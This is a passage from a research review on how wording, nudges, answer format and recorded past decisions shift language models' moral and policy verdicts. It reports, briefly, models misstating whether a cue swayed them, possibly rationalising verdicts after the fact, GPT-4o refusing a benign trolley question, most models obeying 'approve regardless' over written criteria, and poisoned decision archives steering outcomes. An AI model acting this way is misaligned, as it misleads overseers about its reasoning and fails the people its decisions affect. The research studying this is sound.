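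The effect of the outcome clause also depended on the rule at stake, so a single figure for all rules would hide the differences between them. The clause moved choices by an average of 13.9 points in cases about disabling someone and 12.7 points in cases about breaking a promise, but only 5.8 points for deception and 0.4 for cheating.

For comparison, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas, seeing only one version of each. They also moved toward breaking the rule, by 8.3 points with the outcome clause, 10.5 with the emotional detail and 12.2 when the person affected was close to them. On average, the three changes ranked in the opposite order for the models, and Sauter and Schirmer suggest that models respond more to explicit arguments and people more to feeling. They may be right, but the survey can't establish this because the confidence intervals for the three human effects overlap heavily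 and participants were told to follow their first intuition. Most participants were also young and European.

The researchers also checked whether the same cases moved people and models most. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlation was 0.40 for the outcome clause and 0.09 for personal closeness. With only 20 cases, a correlation below about 0.45 is hard to distinguish from chance.

The outcome clause was meant to emphasise benefits that were already part of the case. "Innocent deaths" could be mere emphasis, since the reader already knows that the hostages are in danger. But preventing "further crimes by the gang" is a new reason to kill the leader, so a model that becomes more willing to kill may be responding properly. The relational version plainly changes the facts. The emotional version arguably does too, because the screams are evidence of how much the hostages are suffering.

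In the ward example, the equivalent change would be to add that a last visit "could spare the family years of regret". A nurse could give this some weight without being inconsistent. The added clause doesn't change the question, so it doesn't direct the model to judge by outcomes, but it does make one outcome harder to overlook.

The experiment had no version with an irrelevant addition, so the extra text alone may have caused the shift. Sauter and Schirmer list this among its limitations. The results of van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that length is not the main cause, since adding an irrelevant sentence to a personal conflict flipped 8.1% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the prompt. A more serious problem is that every added phrase favoured breaking the rule, so the models may simply have followed cues about which answer the writer wanted. If a clause about the harm of killing the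 leader, such as the risk of retaliation, moved models the other way, that would suggest they were weighing outcomes.

The researchers also found that they could strengthen or weaken these shifts in one model by changing its internal activations.

### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

Changing the question can affect a model's answers much more than adding a clause. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, gave more utilitarian answers (those that save the larger number of people) than GPT-4o, which does not reason first. If reasoning had this effect in general, it would move models from citing rules to weighing outcomes without any cue in the prompt.

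Their trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and then tried three other wordings: reversing the order of "Yes or No", describing the case instead of naming it, and asking whether it was "morally permissible" to pull the lever. The footbridge prompts followed the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers in 100 runs of each prompt. Unlike the GPT-4o models, the o3 models reason before answering.

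| Case and model | Original | Order reversed | Case described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
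| Footbridge, o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

The original claim about the trolley problem rested on a single prompt. With that prompt, GPT-4o said "yes" 14% of the time and "no" 17%, and the other 69% of its answers were refusals or gave no clear verdict. The low rate of "yes" answers therefore doesn't show that it was following a rule against killing. Himmelreich attributes the 69% to safety training, which makes the model cautious when a user asks for advice about a deadly act. When the prompt described the case instead of asking for advice, GPT-4o said "yes" every time. GPT-4o-mini, which also doesn't reason before answering, said "yes" every time even with the original prompt.

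The footbridge result holds only in part. When the prompt described the case, the two reasoning models accepted the push in 71% and 43% of runs, and the other two never did. But with the original wording, o3-mini refused to answer in 86% of runs and o3 in 55%, and both said "no" more often than "yes". Reasoning therefore makes a model look utilitarian in only some of the table's conditions.

Himmelreich treats the wordings as equivalent, which seems right for reversing "Yes or No" and nearly right for describing a case already familiar to the model. But asking whether an act is permissible changes the question, because a permissible act isn't always what one should do. A nurse may stay after her shift, for example, but doesn't have to. GPT-4o-mini called the push in the footbridge case permissible but almost never recommended it, and those answers are consistent in principle. It is doubtful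 that this distinction explains them, though, since the model also answered "yes" to a trolley prompt that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

GPT-4o's answers to the original trolley prompt also changed between test dates. It answered "yes" in 30% of 1,000 runs on 5 March 2026 and in 14% of 100 runs nine days later, with the same model version and settings. The drop is too large to be sampling error. Himmelreich suspects a change in the software around the model, perhaps its safety filters. An experimenter who runs the neutral prompt one week and the cued prompt the next could therefore mistake such a change for an effect of the cue.

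### Viewpoint and answer format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their Reddit disputes to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. Changes of viewpoint flipped about three times as many verdicts as trivial edits did. In about 38% of the disputes, trivial edits left the verdict unchanged but a change of viewpoint flipped it. The researchers conclude that models treat the narrator's perspective as morally relevant.

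The details of the prompts make this less certain. The original posts were already in the first person, and the "first-person" version mainly removed references to Reddit and its slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" The model was also told to choose from different labels. For the original posts, it used the forum's labels, such as "You're the Asshole", and for the rewritten posts it used labels about who was in the wrong or at fault. People can be at fault without being assholes, so the new labels may have changed the question the model was answering.

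This version hardly changed the viewpoint but flipped 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person version, which turned the narrator into "the main person", flipped 27.3%. Flip rates don't simply add up, but the small difference between these two suggests that much of the apparent effect of viewpoint came from the new question and labels. The trivial edits kept the original labels, which probably explains part of their much lower flip rate.

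In a separate test, the researchers kept the stories the same and changed only how they asked for a verdict. In the standard format, the model gave its verdict and then an explanation. Another format reversed this order, and a third moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message usually written by an application's developer. Verdicts agreed between these formats only 67.6% of the time.

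On unedited stories, moving the instructions flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, even though GPT-4.1 was more consistent when the same prompt was rerun. The format also affected how often models put the blame entirely on one side. They did so in 67% of cases when the explanation came first, 71% in the standard format, and 79% when the instructions were in the system prompt.

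The figures for format and content come from different samples, which weakens van Nuenen and Sachdeva's conclusion that format matters more. The format test used equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, as judged by GPT-4.1. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed only the other person, and these were by far the most stable. The format test therefore had a larger share of less stable cases, which raised its flip rate. The format effect is still well above the noise floor, but the choice of cases may explain part of its lead over the viewpoint effect.

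Four models that reason before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still had an overall flip rate of 19.4% on the same balanced sample.

The order of verdict and explanation, the labels and the position of the instructions don't refer to rules or outcomes. Changing them should count as empty rewording, except for the labels, which can alter the question. A study of switching therefore needs identical formats for the rule prompt and the outcome prompt. Otherwise a difference in layout could produce more flips than the cue does.

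### Pushes toward one answer

Blandfort and colleagues used cues that openly favour one side. In their main task, a model chooses which of two groups to save from death, such as three men or five women. The researchers ran each choice without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue favouring the other. The seven kinds of cue included an emotional appeal ("It would make me really happy"), a survey result, the user's own preference, a claim about what a thoughtful AI assistant would do, and a set of three worked examples in which the smaller group was saved.

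The researchers tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. The average shift was 15.0 points on the rescue task, 12.3 points on a set of everyday dilemmas and 17.7 points on a test of social stereotypes. In one extreme case from the stereotype test, DeepSeek chose one group 47% of the time without a cue. Adding a sentence about what a helpful assistant would do changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence named. That test normally lets a model answer "unknown", but the researchers removed this option. A model with no basis for choosing may be easily swayed by a hint, so the figure probably overstates how easily a hint changes a reasoned verdict.

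Some cues had the opposite effect to the one intended. Of the statistically significant shifts, 17.7% went against the cue on the rescue task and 10.5% on the stereotype test, but almost none did on the everyday dilemmas. Many of these reversals came from GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off, where 75% of the significant shifts on the rescue task went the wrong way. On the same task, cues against a model's existing preference backfired twice as often as cues that favoured it. When the researchers asked about such reversals afterwards, models often said that the cue had made no difference.

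Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a milder form of this. When a narrator added "I don't think I did anything wrong here", models blamed the narrator slightly more often. Reports that friends disapproved had a larger effect, raising the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. The friends' disapproval could be evidence about the quarrel, unlike the narrator's opinion of himself, so some change in the verdicts may be reasonable.

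On the rescue task, reasoning weakened appeals to emotion, user preferences and role-play by about 65% on average, but more than tripled the effect of the three worked examples. Blandfort and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model takes the examples as evidence of a hidden rule for the task. The examples are the closest thing to precedent in these experiments, because the model sees how similar cases were decided and decides the next one the same way. However, they gave no reasons and had no authority.

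All seven cues recommend an answer without specifying what kind of reason should support it. When a nurse says "I'd prefer to let her in", for example, the model could agree by citing either a duty to families or the effects of letting her in. In the everyday dilemmas, the cue favoured a value associated with one option instead of the option itself, but a value can support a rule as easily as an outcome.

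In about 40% of the cases where models had shown no detectable preference on the rescue task and the stereotype test, they were easier to push one way than the other. This matters for fairness on the ward because the imbalance makes the effect of a biased prompt harder to predict, and a hospital that tested only neutral prompts would miss it.

### What short cases cannot show

These experiments give plenty of evidence that wording changes models' choices, but a choice alone doesn't show whether the model relied on rules or precedents or weighed outcomes. Even agreement to sacrifice one person to save several in the trolley problem is hard to interpret. Himmelreich cites research on people by Kahane and colleagues (2015), which found that accepting such sacrifices does not reliably go with an impartial concern for the greater good.

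Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected an explanation with every verdict. They measured how confident the explanations sounded by counting words such as "clearly" and "perhaps", and found that third-person stories produced more confident explanations. Classifying the same explanations by whether they cite rules or outcomes would show whether the reasons changed along with the verdicts.

Most of the studies also force a choice between fixed answers. In the ward dilemma, a nurse could allow twenty minutes, call the doctor or move the father to a side room. A model that would suggest one of these under every wording can still appear to change its judgment if it has to say yes or no. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the story, with no instruction to judge it, 21% of the responses contained no verdict, and the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. These figures are rough,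 because another model sorted the responses and matched human raters only about half the time. But they suggest that models give some of the verdicts in such experiments only because the prompt requires one.

Researchers choose hard cases because rewording rarely changes models' answers to easy ones. Oh and Demberg found that models that were unstable on dilemmas about self-driving cars stayed accurate across wordings when the cases involved no conflict of values. Flip rates from dilemmas are therefore of little use for predicting how models would behave in a hospital where most requests are routine, but they may be a fair guide to the requests that staff would most want help with, such as the daughter's.

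Finally, the rules in these vignettes are mostly general principles like "do not kill", which have no official wording, listed exceptions or enforcer, and no record of past decisions that a model could consult. A model's willingness to set aside such a principle in a story about hostages is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a written visiting policy and a file of past decisions.

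## Experiments with written rules, court cases and past decisions

Several researchers have asked language models to decide cases in settings that have written rules and a record of earlier cases, such as courts, refund desks and hospital wards. Their experiments are the most direct evidence of how a past decision affects a model's verdict. They also show how closely models follow written criteria when the prompt adds an appeal to sympathy.

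### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, compared the influence of precedent and sympathy on judges. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal, with invented briefs on a single point of law. They varied the weak precedent and the legally irrelevant description of the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect. The share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants.

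In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the sympathetic portrait did not. Law students had responded similarly in the same experiment.

Posner and Saran then tried to prompt the model to rule more like the judges. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, which Claude drafted and they edited, describes some of the prompts. One asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and another explicitly told it to consider sympathy. The model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 version of the paper reports "little success" with such prompts, and the October revision reports no success.

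The contrast with human judges is uncertain because each comparison in the original experiment is between two groups of about 16 judges, which gives a margin of error of roughly 35 percentage points. The experiment could therefore have missed a precedent effect of 20 or 30 points. It is also unclear how much a weak precedent should affect a decision, so GPT-4o's strong response to it is not clearly more legally sound than the judges' response.

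In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that models may behave this way because they learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment also gave written reasons, which discussed the precedent and policy but didn't mention the defendant's character. A model trained on documents like these could learn to decide cases on the grounds that judges give in writing.

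### A car accident and two kinds of law

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), repeats an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident, in which the outcome depended on whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Judges whose imaginary court was in Wyoming had to use a rule that selects the law of the place where the accident happened. Those in South Dakota had to use a standard that selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which gives the judge more discretion. The experiment also varied which side was more sympathetic.

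There was at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. The sympathy effect in the war-crimes appeal may therefore depend on the kind of case.

GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time under both the rule and the standard, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro was also correct every time, but some other models were not.

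A score of 52% is consistent with guessing between two states, but some of the judges may have been choosing the result they thought fair. Klerman and Spamann (2021), in an earlier version of the paper, reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. Because the design varied which state's law applied, a judge who always awarded full compensation would be legally correct about half the time. Such judges cannot be told apart by the score alone from judges who misread the law, and Posner said in his lecture that some judges did make legal or factual mistakes.

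*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, following Klerman and Spamann. Posner and Saran acknowledge that this can be unfair to judges applying a standard, because they may be using the discretion the standard gives them.

Posner and Saran also argue in *Judge AI* that departing from a rule can be good judging. They write that the judges' "apparent weakness" is a strength, because judges can set a rule aside when following it would lead to a bad result. They add that GPT-4o decided much as students did, so anyone who thinks professionals are better judges than students must conclude that GPT-4o is worse than the professionals. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, and Rapoport, a law professor, quote these passages in an August 2025 column.

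The comparison with students gives the argument some support, but students could be worse judges for reasons unrelated to following precedent too closely. The war-crimes experiment doesn't clearly show judges departing wisely from precedent. A defendant's appealing character is not a consequence of the ruling, so judges who responded to it weren't necessarily avoiding a bad result. The judges who awarded full compensation after the car accident are a better example.

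Norton, the judge, describes a stricter practice. If the law compels her to set a bad precedent, she does so, perhaps adding a footnote that she dislikes the result or asking the higher court to reconsider. Her practice is close to that of Rawls's judge, who applies the law and leaves its effects to the legislator. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) allows for both following precedent and weighing outcomes. It argues that precedent constrains judges only if they sometimes follow decisions they disagree with, but that when past cases support several rules equally well, judges choose among them by considering justice or policy. On that view, weighing outcomes is most legitimate in close cases.

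### Three past refund decisions

The most detailed experiment on precedent deals with close cases. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to approve or deny requests under written policies and showed them three past cases with each request. Each past case consisted of its facts and the recorded decision. The researchers changed the facts and the decision separately while keeping the new request the same.

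In one request, a customer wants a refund for a game bought 9 days ago on Steam, an online game store. The customer has played it for 3 hours and wants the refund because an update removed the online co-op mode that the store page had advertised. The policy guarantees a refund if the customer asks within 14 days of purchase and has played for under 2 hours. Other requests go to a review, which may grant a refund. The customer is over the playtime limit but has a decent complaint.

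The three past cases repeat the complaint with a few details changed. In one, the customer wants a refund for in-game currency, which is not refundable under the policy. In another, the customer was banned for cheating, which forfeits the right to a refund. In the third, the customer bought the game 200 days ago and played it for 120 hours. The policy appears to rule out a refund in all three cases.

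DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided the request six times in each condition. Without past cases, it approved the request once. With the three past cases recorded as denials, it never approved it, and with the same cases recorded as approvals, it approved it all six times. One of its explanations cited "similar past cases". The last two prompts differed only in the word after "Decision:" in each past case.

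Yao and colleagues repeated this with 65 requests under paraphrases of nine public policies, including airline refunds, phone warranties and relief from tax penalties. They chose the requests from 310 candidates because DeepSeek had approved each one in some but not all of four trial runs. Each request had two sets of past cases. The approve-side cases were versions of the request that deserved approval under the policy, such as the same game played for under 2 hours, and the deny-side cases were versions that deserved denial. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the new request.

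| Decision recorded for the past cases | Approve-side facts | Deny-side facts |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

The label effect is the rise in approval when the recorded decisions change from "deny" to "approve". It was 38.5 points (44.1 − 5.6) with the approve-side facts and 44.9 points (73.6 − 28.7) with the deny-side facts, an average of 41.7. On the same requests, the effect was 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. On a second set of 34 requests under invented policies, it was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

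Random variation does not explain changes of this size. In a related test with the invented policies, rerunning the same prompt changed 14.7% of DeepSeek's decisions, but such changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out when averaged.

The effect was between 40.8 and 46.3 points whether the past cases came from the user, the model's own earlier turn or a database lookup. When DeepSeek reasoned before answering, the effect fell from 55.1 to 37.5 points. Part of that drop may have come from DeepSeek becoming stricter in general, since reasoning also lowered its approval rate without past cases from 54.4% to 25.0%.

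### How the facts of past cases push the other way

In the table's row without recorded decisions, DeepSeek and Luna approved fewer requests when shown three strong, approve-side cases than when shown deny-side cases. DeepSeek's approval rate was 33.1% with approve-side cases and 59.2% with deny-side cases, a difference of about 26 points. Luna's difference was 21 points.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the model compares the request with the cases shown alongside it. A customer who played for 3 hours seems to have played too long when the other three played for under 2. Most of the difference does come from the approve-side cases. Compared with a database lookup that returned nothing, they lowered approval by 22.3 points, while the 6.7-point rise with deny-side cases was too small to distinguish from chance.

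A comparison like this could be useful if it exposed real weaknesses in the request. To check, three people judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone. They agreed on approval for 19, denial for 20 and insufficient information for one. If the approve-side cases were correcting the model's mistakes, they should have lowered approval mainly on the requests that people would deny. Relative to the deny-side cases, they lowered approval by similar amounts in both groups, 24.6 points on requests that people would approve and 23.3 points on those that people would deny.

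The comparison often moved the model away from the human answer. The estimate is too imprecise to show that the effect was equally strong in both groups, because the data are compatible with a difference of about 25 points in either direction.

There are two possible explanations for why strong past cases lower approval. The model may use them to work out what the request lacks and then count that against it, even when the policy leaves the point to discretion. Or the model may simply apply a higher standard after seeing strong cases, whatever they have in common with the request. An experiment to separate the two would need strong past cases that deserve approval for some unrelated reason. Comparing the request with these cases would not show that it lacks anything, so only the second explanation predicts that they would lower approval.

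The facts and the recorded decisions also combine in a way a lawyer would recognise. Deny-side cases are weaker than the new request, so a company that approved them has even more reason to approve this one, and that combination produced the highest approval rate, 73.6%. Approve-side cases are stronger, so a company that refused them should refuse this one too, and that combination produced the lowest rate, 5.6%. This reasoning can't explain the row without recorded decisions, but it makes the model's response to the other two rows look less arbitrary.

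The written policy gives little guidance on discretionary refunds, so it was reasonable to consult past decisions. But in both of these combinations, the recorded decisions contradict the policy. An approved refund for a banned player should make a careful reviewer suspect the record. The prompt told the models to apply the written criteria and never said that past decisions were binding.

Correct records also have a drawback, since they made DeepSeek approve fewer requests. It approved 55.1% without past cases, 44.1% with strong cases correctly recorded as approvals, and 28.7% with weak cases correctly recorded as denials. A company that added an accurate file of either kind would therefore make this model stricter on close calls.

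### When the past cases come from a different request

If models treat past decisions as precedents, a recorded decision should count more when its case is similar to the current request. Yao and colleagues tested this by giving DeepSeek past cases that belonged to a different request under the same policy. The label effect fell from 42.7 points to 9.0, with a confidence interval whose lower end was zero. The effect of the facts fell less, from 29.0 points to 22.3, and that drop could be due to chance.

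The drop in the label effect is roughly what a lawyer would hope for. But the borrowed cases also differed in their facts and in the rules they relied on, so the drop doesn't prove that the model judged similarity as a court would. The effect of the facts is harder to defend, since it hardly depended on whether the past cases resembled the request.

The label effect also depended on how close the decision was. With borrowed past cases, it was 13.1 points on requests that DeepSeek sometimes approved and sometimes denied on its own, and essentially zero on those it always denied. On requests it always approved, the estimate was 9.8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. This fits van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that models change their verdicts more often on cases where they are already unstable.

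But instability can't fully explain the label effect. Luna decided 45 of the 65 public-policy requests the same way in all six runs without past cases, and the label effect on those 45 was still 27.2 points when the past cases were near-copies. Six identical answers don't prove that a case is easy, but a hospital couldn't assume that a misleading file would leave a model's consistent decisions unchanged.

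Yao and colleagues also tested how errors in the recorded decisions affect DeepSeek. They stored past cases under the invented policies, reversed a quarter of the recorded decisions, and used a keyword search to choose which three cases DeepSeek saw. Compared with its decisions on the accurate archive, DeepSeek's decisions moved 18.3 points toward the errors when the reversals were random, and 40.2 points when the reversals affected the cases most likely to appear in a search.

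Telling DeepSeek to work out each past decision again itself reduced these figures to 10.8 and 39.2, so the instruction had almost no effect in the harder condition. Having a model decide each past case afresh before DeepSeek received it reduced the shift to under 10 points in both conditions, but this procedure introduced its own errors. On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, which counts those errors, it removed an estimated 31 to 50% of the shift, short of their 70% target.

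### Hardship stories and a credit score

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found that adding emotional stories to cases with explicit criteria barely changed language models' decisions. They gave eight models nine scenarios from healthcare, finance and education. In one, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 applies for a mortgage refinance that requires at least 680, so the correct decision is to deny the application.

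The researchers then changed the prompt in three ways. The emotional version adds a vivid account of insecure housing and personal danger. The neutral version adds an unrelated passage, such as one about a botanical garden. The evidence version raises the credit score to 700, which should change the decision to an approval.

Adding a long emotional story to a prompt changes both its emotional content and its length. If a model denied the short version and approved the long one, either change could be the cause. Chun and Elkins therefore kept the neutral passage within 10% of the emotional one's length and compared those two versions. They also varied the strength of the emotion and wrote each story in both fluent and fragmented prose, which gave 162 prompts in all.

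They report the difference in approval rates as Cohen's *h*, a measure of the distance between two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

The formula gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, where a few percentage points matter more. From an approval rate of 50%, an *h* of 0.3 means a rise to about 65%, and an *h* of 0.8 a rise to about 86%. The emotional stories had an *h* of 0.003, a change of about 0.15 percentage points from the same starting rate. The label effects in Yao and colleagues' table have an *h* close to 1.

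A model that ignored everything would also get an *h* near zero, so the version with changed evidence is a necessary check. Models responded correctly to the changed evidence in 82.2% of tests. They were clearly using the facts, though the failures in the remaining tests suggest that a little of the stability may have been rigidity.

The original prompts stated that such stories were inadmissible, which makes the result less surprising. But the effect stayed negligible when the researchers removed the instruction to ignore the stories. In another variation, they removed the rules on inadmissible material and put the story among the case facts as the applicant's own statement. Approval then rose by an estimated 2.3%, which was not statistically significant. When they extended the experiment to immigration cases, where the law allows more exceptions, they found a detectable but tiny shift of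 0.8 percentage points.

Chun and Elkins compare their result with effects of 0.3 to 0.8 in studies of people and describe the models as about a hundred times steadier. The human figures come from other experiments, including some on jurors who had heard inadmissible evidence. Nobody gave loan officers the same mortgage file as the models, so the ratio is only a rough comparison.

The models were not steady against everything. When the prompt contained a direct instruction to approve regardless, seven of the eight complied.

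### Why recorded decisions move models and hardship stories don't

The criteria decide some cases more fully than others. A score of 672 is below 680 regardless of the story that accompanies it. Steam's policy lets a reviewer decide requests that fall outside its limits, so other factors can affect the decision. Yao and colleagues chose their requests because DeepSeek had already given conflicting decisions on them.

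The added material also differs in relevance. Chun and Elkins wrote their stories to be irrelevant to the criteria; a customer's hardship, for example, doesn't indicate their credit score. A record of how the company treated three similar customers is some evidence of how it uses its discretion. A model can therefore respond to the record and ignore the story without being inconsistent.

To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to add each kind of material to each kind of case. Existing studies cover these four combinations unevenly.

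| | Emotional or sympathetic material | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Criteria settle the case** | Almost no effect (Chun and Elkins) | Inconclusive (Yao and colleagues) |
| **Case leaves room for judgment** | No effect on GPT-4o in one appeal (Posner and Saran) | 31 to 54 points with near-copies (Yao and colleagues) |

The inconclusive result comes from 24 cases that can each be decided with one step of arithmetic, such as counting the days since a purchase. DeepSeek got 79.9% right with no past cases, 93.8% with correctly decided ones and 81.2% with wrongly decided ones. It was about as accurate with wrong records as with none, so clear criteria may protect a model from wrong records. But the 12.5-point gap between correct and wrong records has an interval from slightly below zero to 31.9.

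The war-crimes appeal is the best evidence that the kind of material in the prompt matters, because precedent and sympathy varied within the same case and only precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions. However, this is a single case and an old model. In Sauter and Schirmer's moral dilemmas, which had no written criteria, emotional details made models more likely to break a rule. A refund policy with a discretionary clause falls between those dilemmas and a credit threshold, so an emotional story might well have some effect on how a model applies it.

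### Would an outcome-focused prompt loosen the hold of precedent?

None of these experiments answers that question. Yao and colleagues told the models in every condition to apply the written criteria and cite them in a one-sentence reason. Chun and Elkins also asked for decisions under set criteria. The prompts that Posner and Saran describe asked GPT-4o to consider sympathy or to predict how other judges would rule, which differs from asking what would follow from each ruling.

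The closest evidence is a study by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (abstract reproduced in Roth, 2026, *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*). They presented trolley problems and similar dilemmas to models as legal decisions, and told the models either to decide on deontological grounds or to balance deontological and utilitarian concerns. GPT-4 was clearly utilitarian and almost entirely ignored the deontological instruction. The reasoning model o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance the two concerns when told to. Among four models from other companies, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the instructions, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo kept a strong utilitarian bias.

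An instruction about what to base a decision on can therefore work on one model and fail on another. GPT-4's utilitarian answers also seem at odds with GPT-4o's adherence to precedent in the war-crimes appeal, although these are different models. The dilemmas contained no past decisions, so they can't show whether telling a model to weigh outcomes would make it depart from precedent.

A small change to Yao and colleagues' materials could test this. Half the prompts would keep the instruction to apply the criteria, and the other half would ask the model to decide by the effects on the customer, the company and other customers. The test would compare the label effect under each instruction, meaning the difference in approval rate between prompts where the past cases are approvals and prompts where they are denials. Suppose that under the criteria instruction the model approves 30% of requests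 when the past cases are denials and 72% when they are approvals, a label effect of 42 points. If the rates under the outcome instruction are 60% and 75%, the effect falls to 15 points, so the past decisions influence the model less. If they are 50% and 92%, the effect is still 42 points, so the model approves more often but depends on the past decisions as much as before. A flip rate could not distinguish these two results, because verdicts change in both.

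The past cases would also need to look more like legal precedents. Those in the refund experiment are marked only "approve" or "deny", with no reasons, no indication of which facts determined the decision, and no statement of whether it is binding.

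## Do the stated reasons drive the verdict?

The judges in the war-crimes appeal left the defendant's character out of their written reasons, although it seems to have influenced them. A model's stated reasons may be no better a guide to what drove its verdict. A model that cites the 8 pm rule may have refused the daughter because of the rule, or it may have refused her for another reason and cited the rule to justify it.

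### Two routes from the cue to the verdict

Suppose a model refuses a visit under the rule prompt, citing visiting hours, but allows it under the outcome prompt, citing the father's last night. The cue may have selected the mode, and reasoning in that mode may have led to the verdict. Or the cue may have changed the verdict directly, perhaps because questions about rules often come before refusals in the model's training text. The model would then have written a reason to match, which is after-the-fact rationalisation. Either process could produce the same two answers.

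An experimenter can test whether the reasoning drives the verdict by replacing the reasoning while keeping the cue the same. If the reasoning drives the verdict, the verdict should change. If the model is rationalising, the verdict should change little, but replacing the verdict should change the stated reason.

In the ward case, an experimenter could test this by swapping the reasoning between prompts. Suppose the model admits the daughter in 30% of runs with the rule prompt and 80% with the outcome prompt. The experimenter then gives the model the rule prompt, followed by reasoning the model wrote under the outcome prompt, and asks only for a verdict. If the model still admits her in 30% of runs, the swapped reasoning made no difference. If it admits her in 70%, the reasoning accounts for (70 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 80% of the effect of changing the prompt.

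The experimenter would first have to delete any sentence that reveals the verdict, such as "so she should come in". Even then, one-sided reasoning can show which verdict the model was already likely to give when it began to write. A large effect would show that the written reasoning affects the final answer, but that reasoning might itself justify a verdict the model was already likely to give.

### Reasons written before and after the choice

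Samway and colleagues compared reasons that models wrote before choosing with reasons they wrote afterwards. In each of their 640 dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must save one of two groups, which vary in size, age, gender, fitness and social status. Half the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and then a decision, and the other half reversed the order. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled the reasons.

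The outcome-based labels include expected years of life, future contributions to society and the number of people who depend on the survivors. The rule-based labels include treating everyone as equals, choosing at random and sparing the innocent before wrongdoers. Some distinctions are subtle. For example, saving the weaker person counts as outcome-based if the reason is that it gives everyone the best chance of surviving, but as rule-based if the reason is simply that the person is vulnerable.

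The researchers' main score, the outcome-based share minus the rule-based share, averaged +0.05 for reasons written before the choice and +0.23 for reasons written after it. If every reason falls into one of the two groups, about 53% of the earlier reasons and about 62% of the later ones were outcome-based. On average, the earlier reasoning was almost evenly balanced, although the paper's abstract describes it as favouring rules. It leaned clearly toward rules only in the dilemmas about gender.

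The order also changed the choices. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), models scored 0.64 when they chose first and 0.79 when they reasoned first. Reasoning first therefore made models more likely to save the larger group, even though it made their stated reasons less outcome-based. This may be partly because a rule-based reason can support saving more people. If every person has equal worth, five lives outweigh one, and models that cited equal worth more often also tended to save the larger group more often.

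Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that chooses first relies on associations from its training, such as a preference for doctors over criminals, and then defends the choice by its outcomes. That would be rationalisation, but the averages can't establish it, because the reasons in the two conditions often defend different choices. It would be better to compare only dilemmas where a model made the same choice in both orders. The prompts also differed in what they called the reasoning. Models kept reasoning first when it was called a "scratchpad", so the researchers renamed it in the choice-first version.

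Across models, reasons written before the choice were a better predictor than reasons written after it of how often a model saved the larger group. This suggests that the earlier reasoning is more informative, although it can still contradict the choice. In one of the paper's examples, a model choosing between five men and five homeless people writes that saving the group of higher social standing may be marginally preferable, then saves the homeless people.

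Every model also gave more rule-based reasons when the groups in a dilemma were the same size and more outcome-based reasons when the sizes differed, and this gap was wider for more capable models. The shift is sensible, because counting lives can't decide between one girl and one elderly woman but does favour saving five elderly women over one girl. A model's average mix of reasons therefore depends heavily on which cases the researcher chose.

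### Why a matching reason proves little

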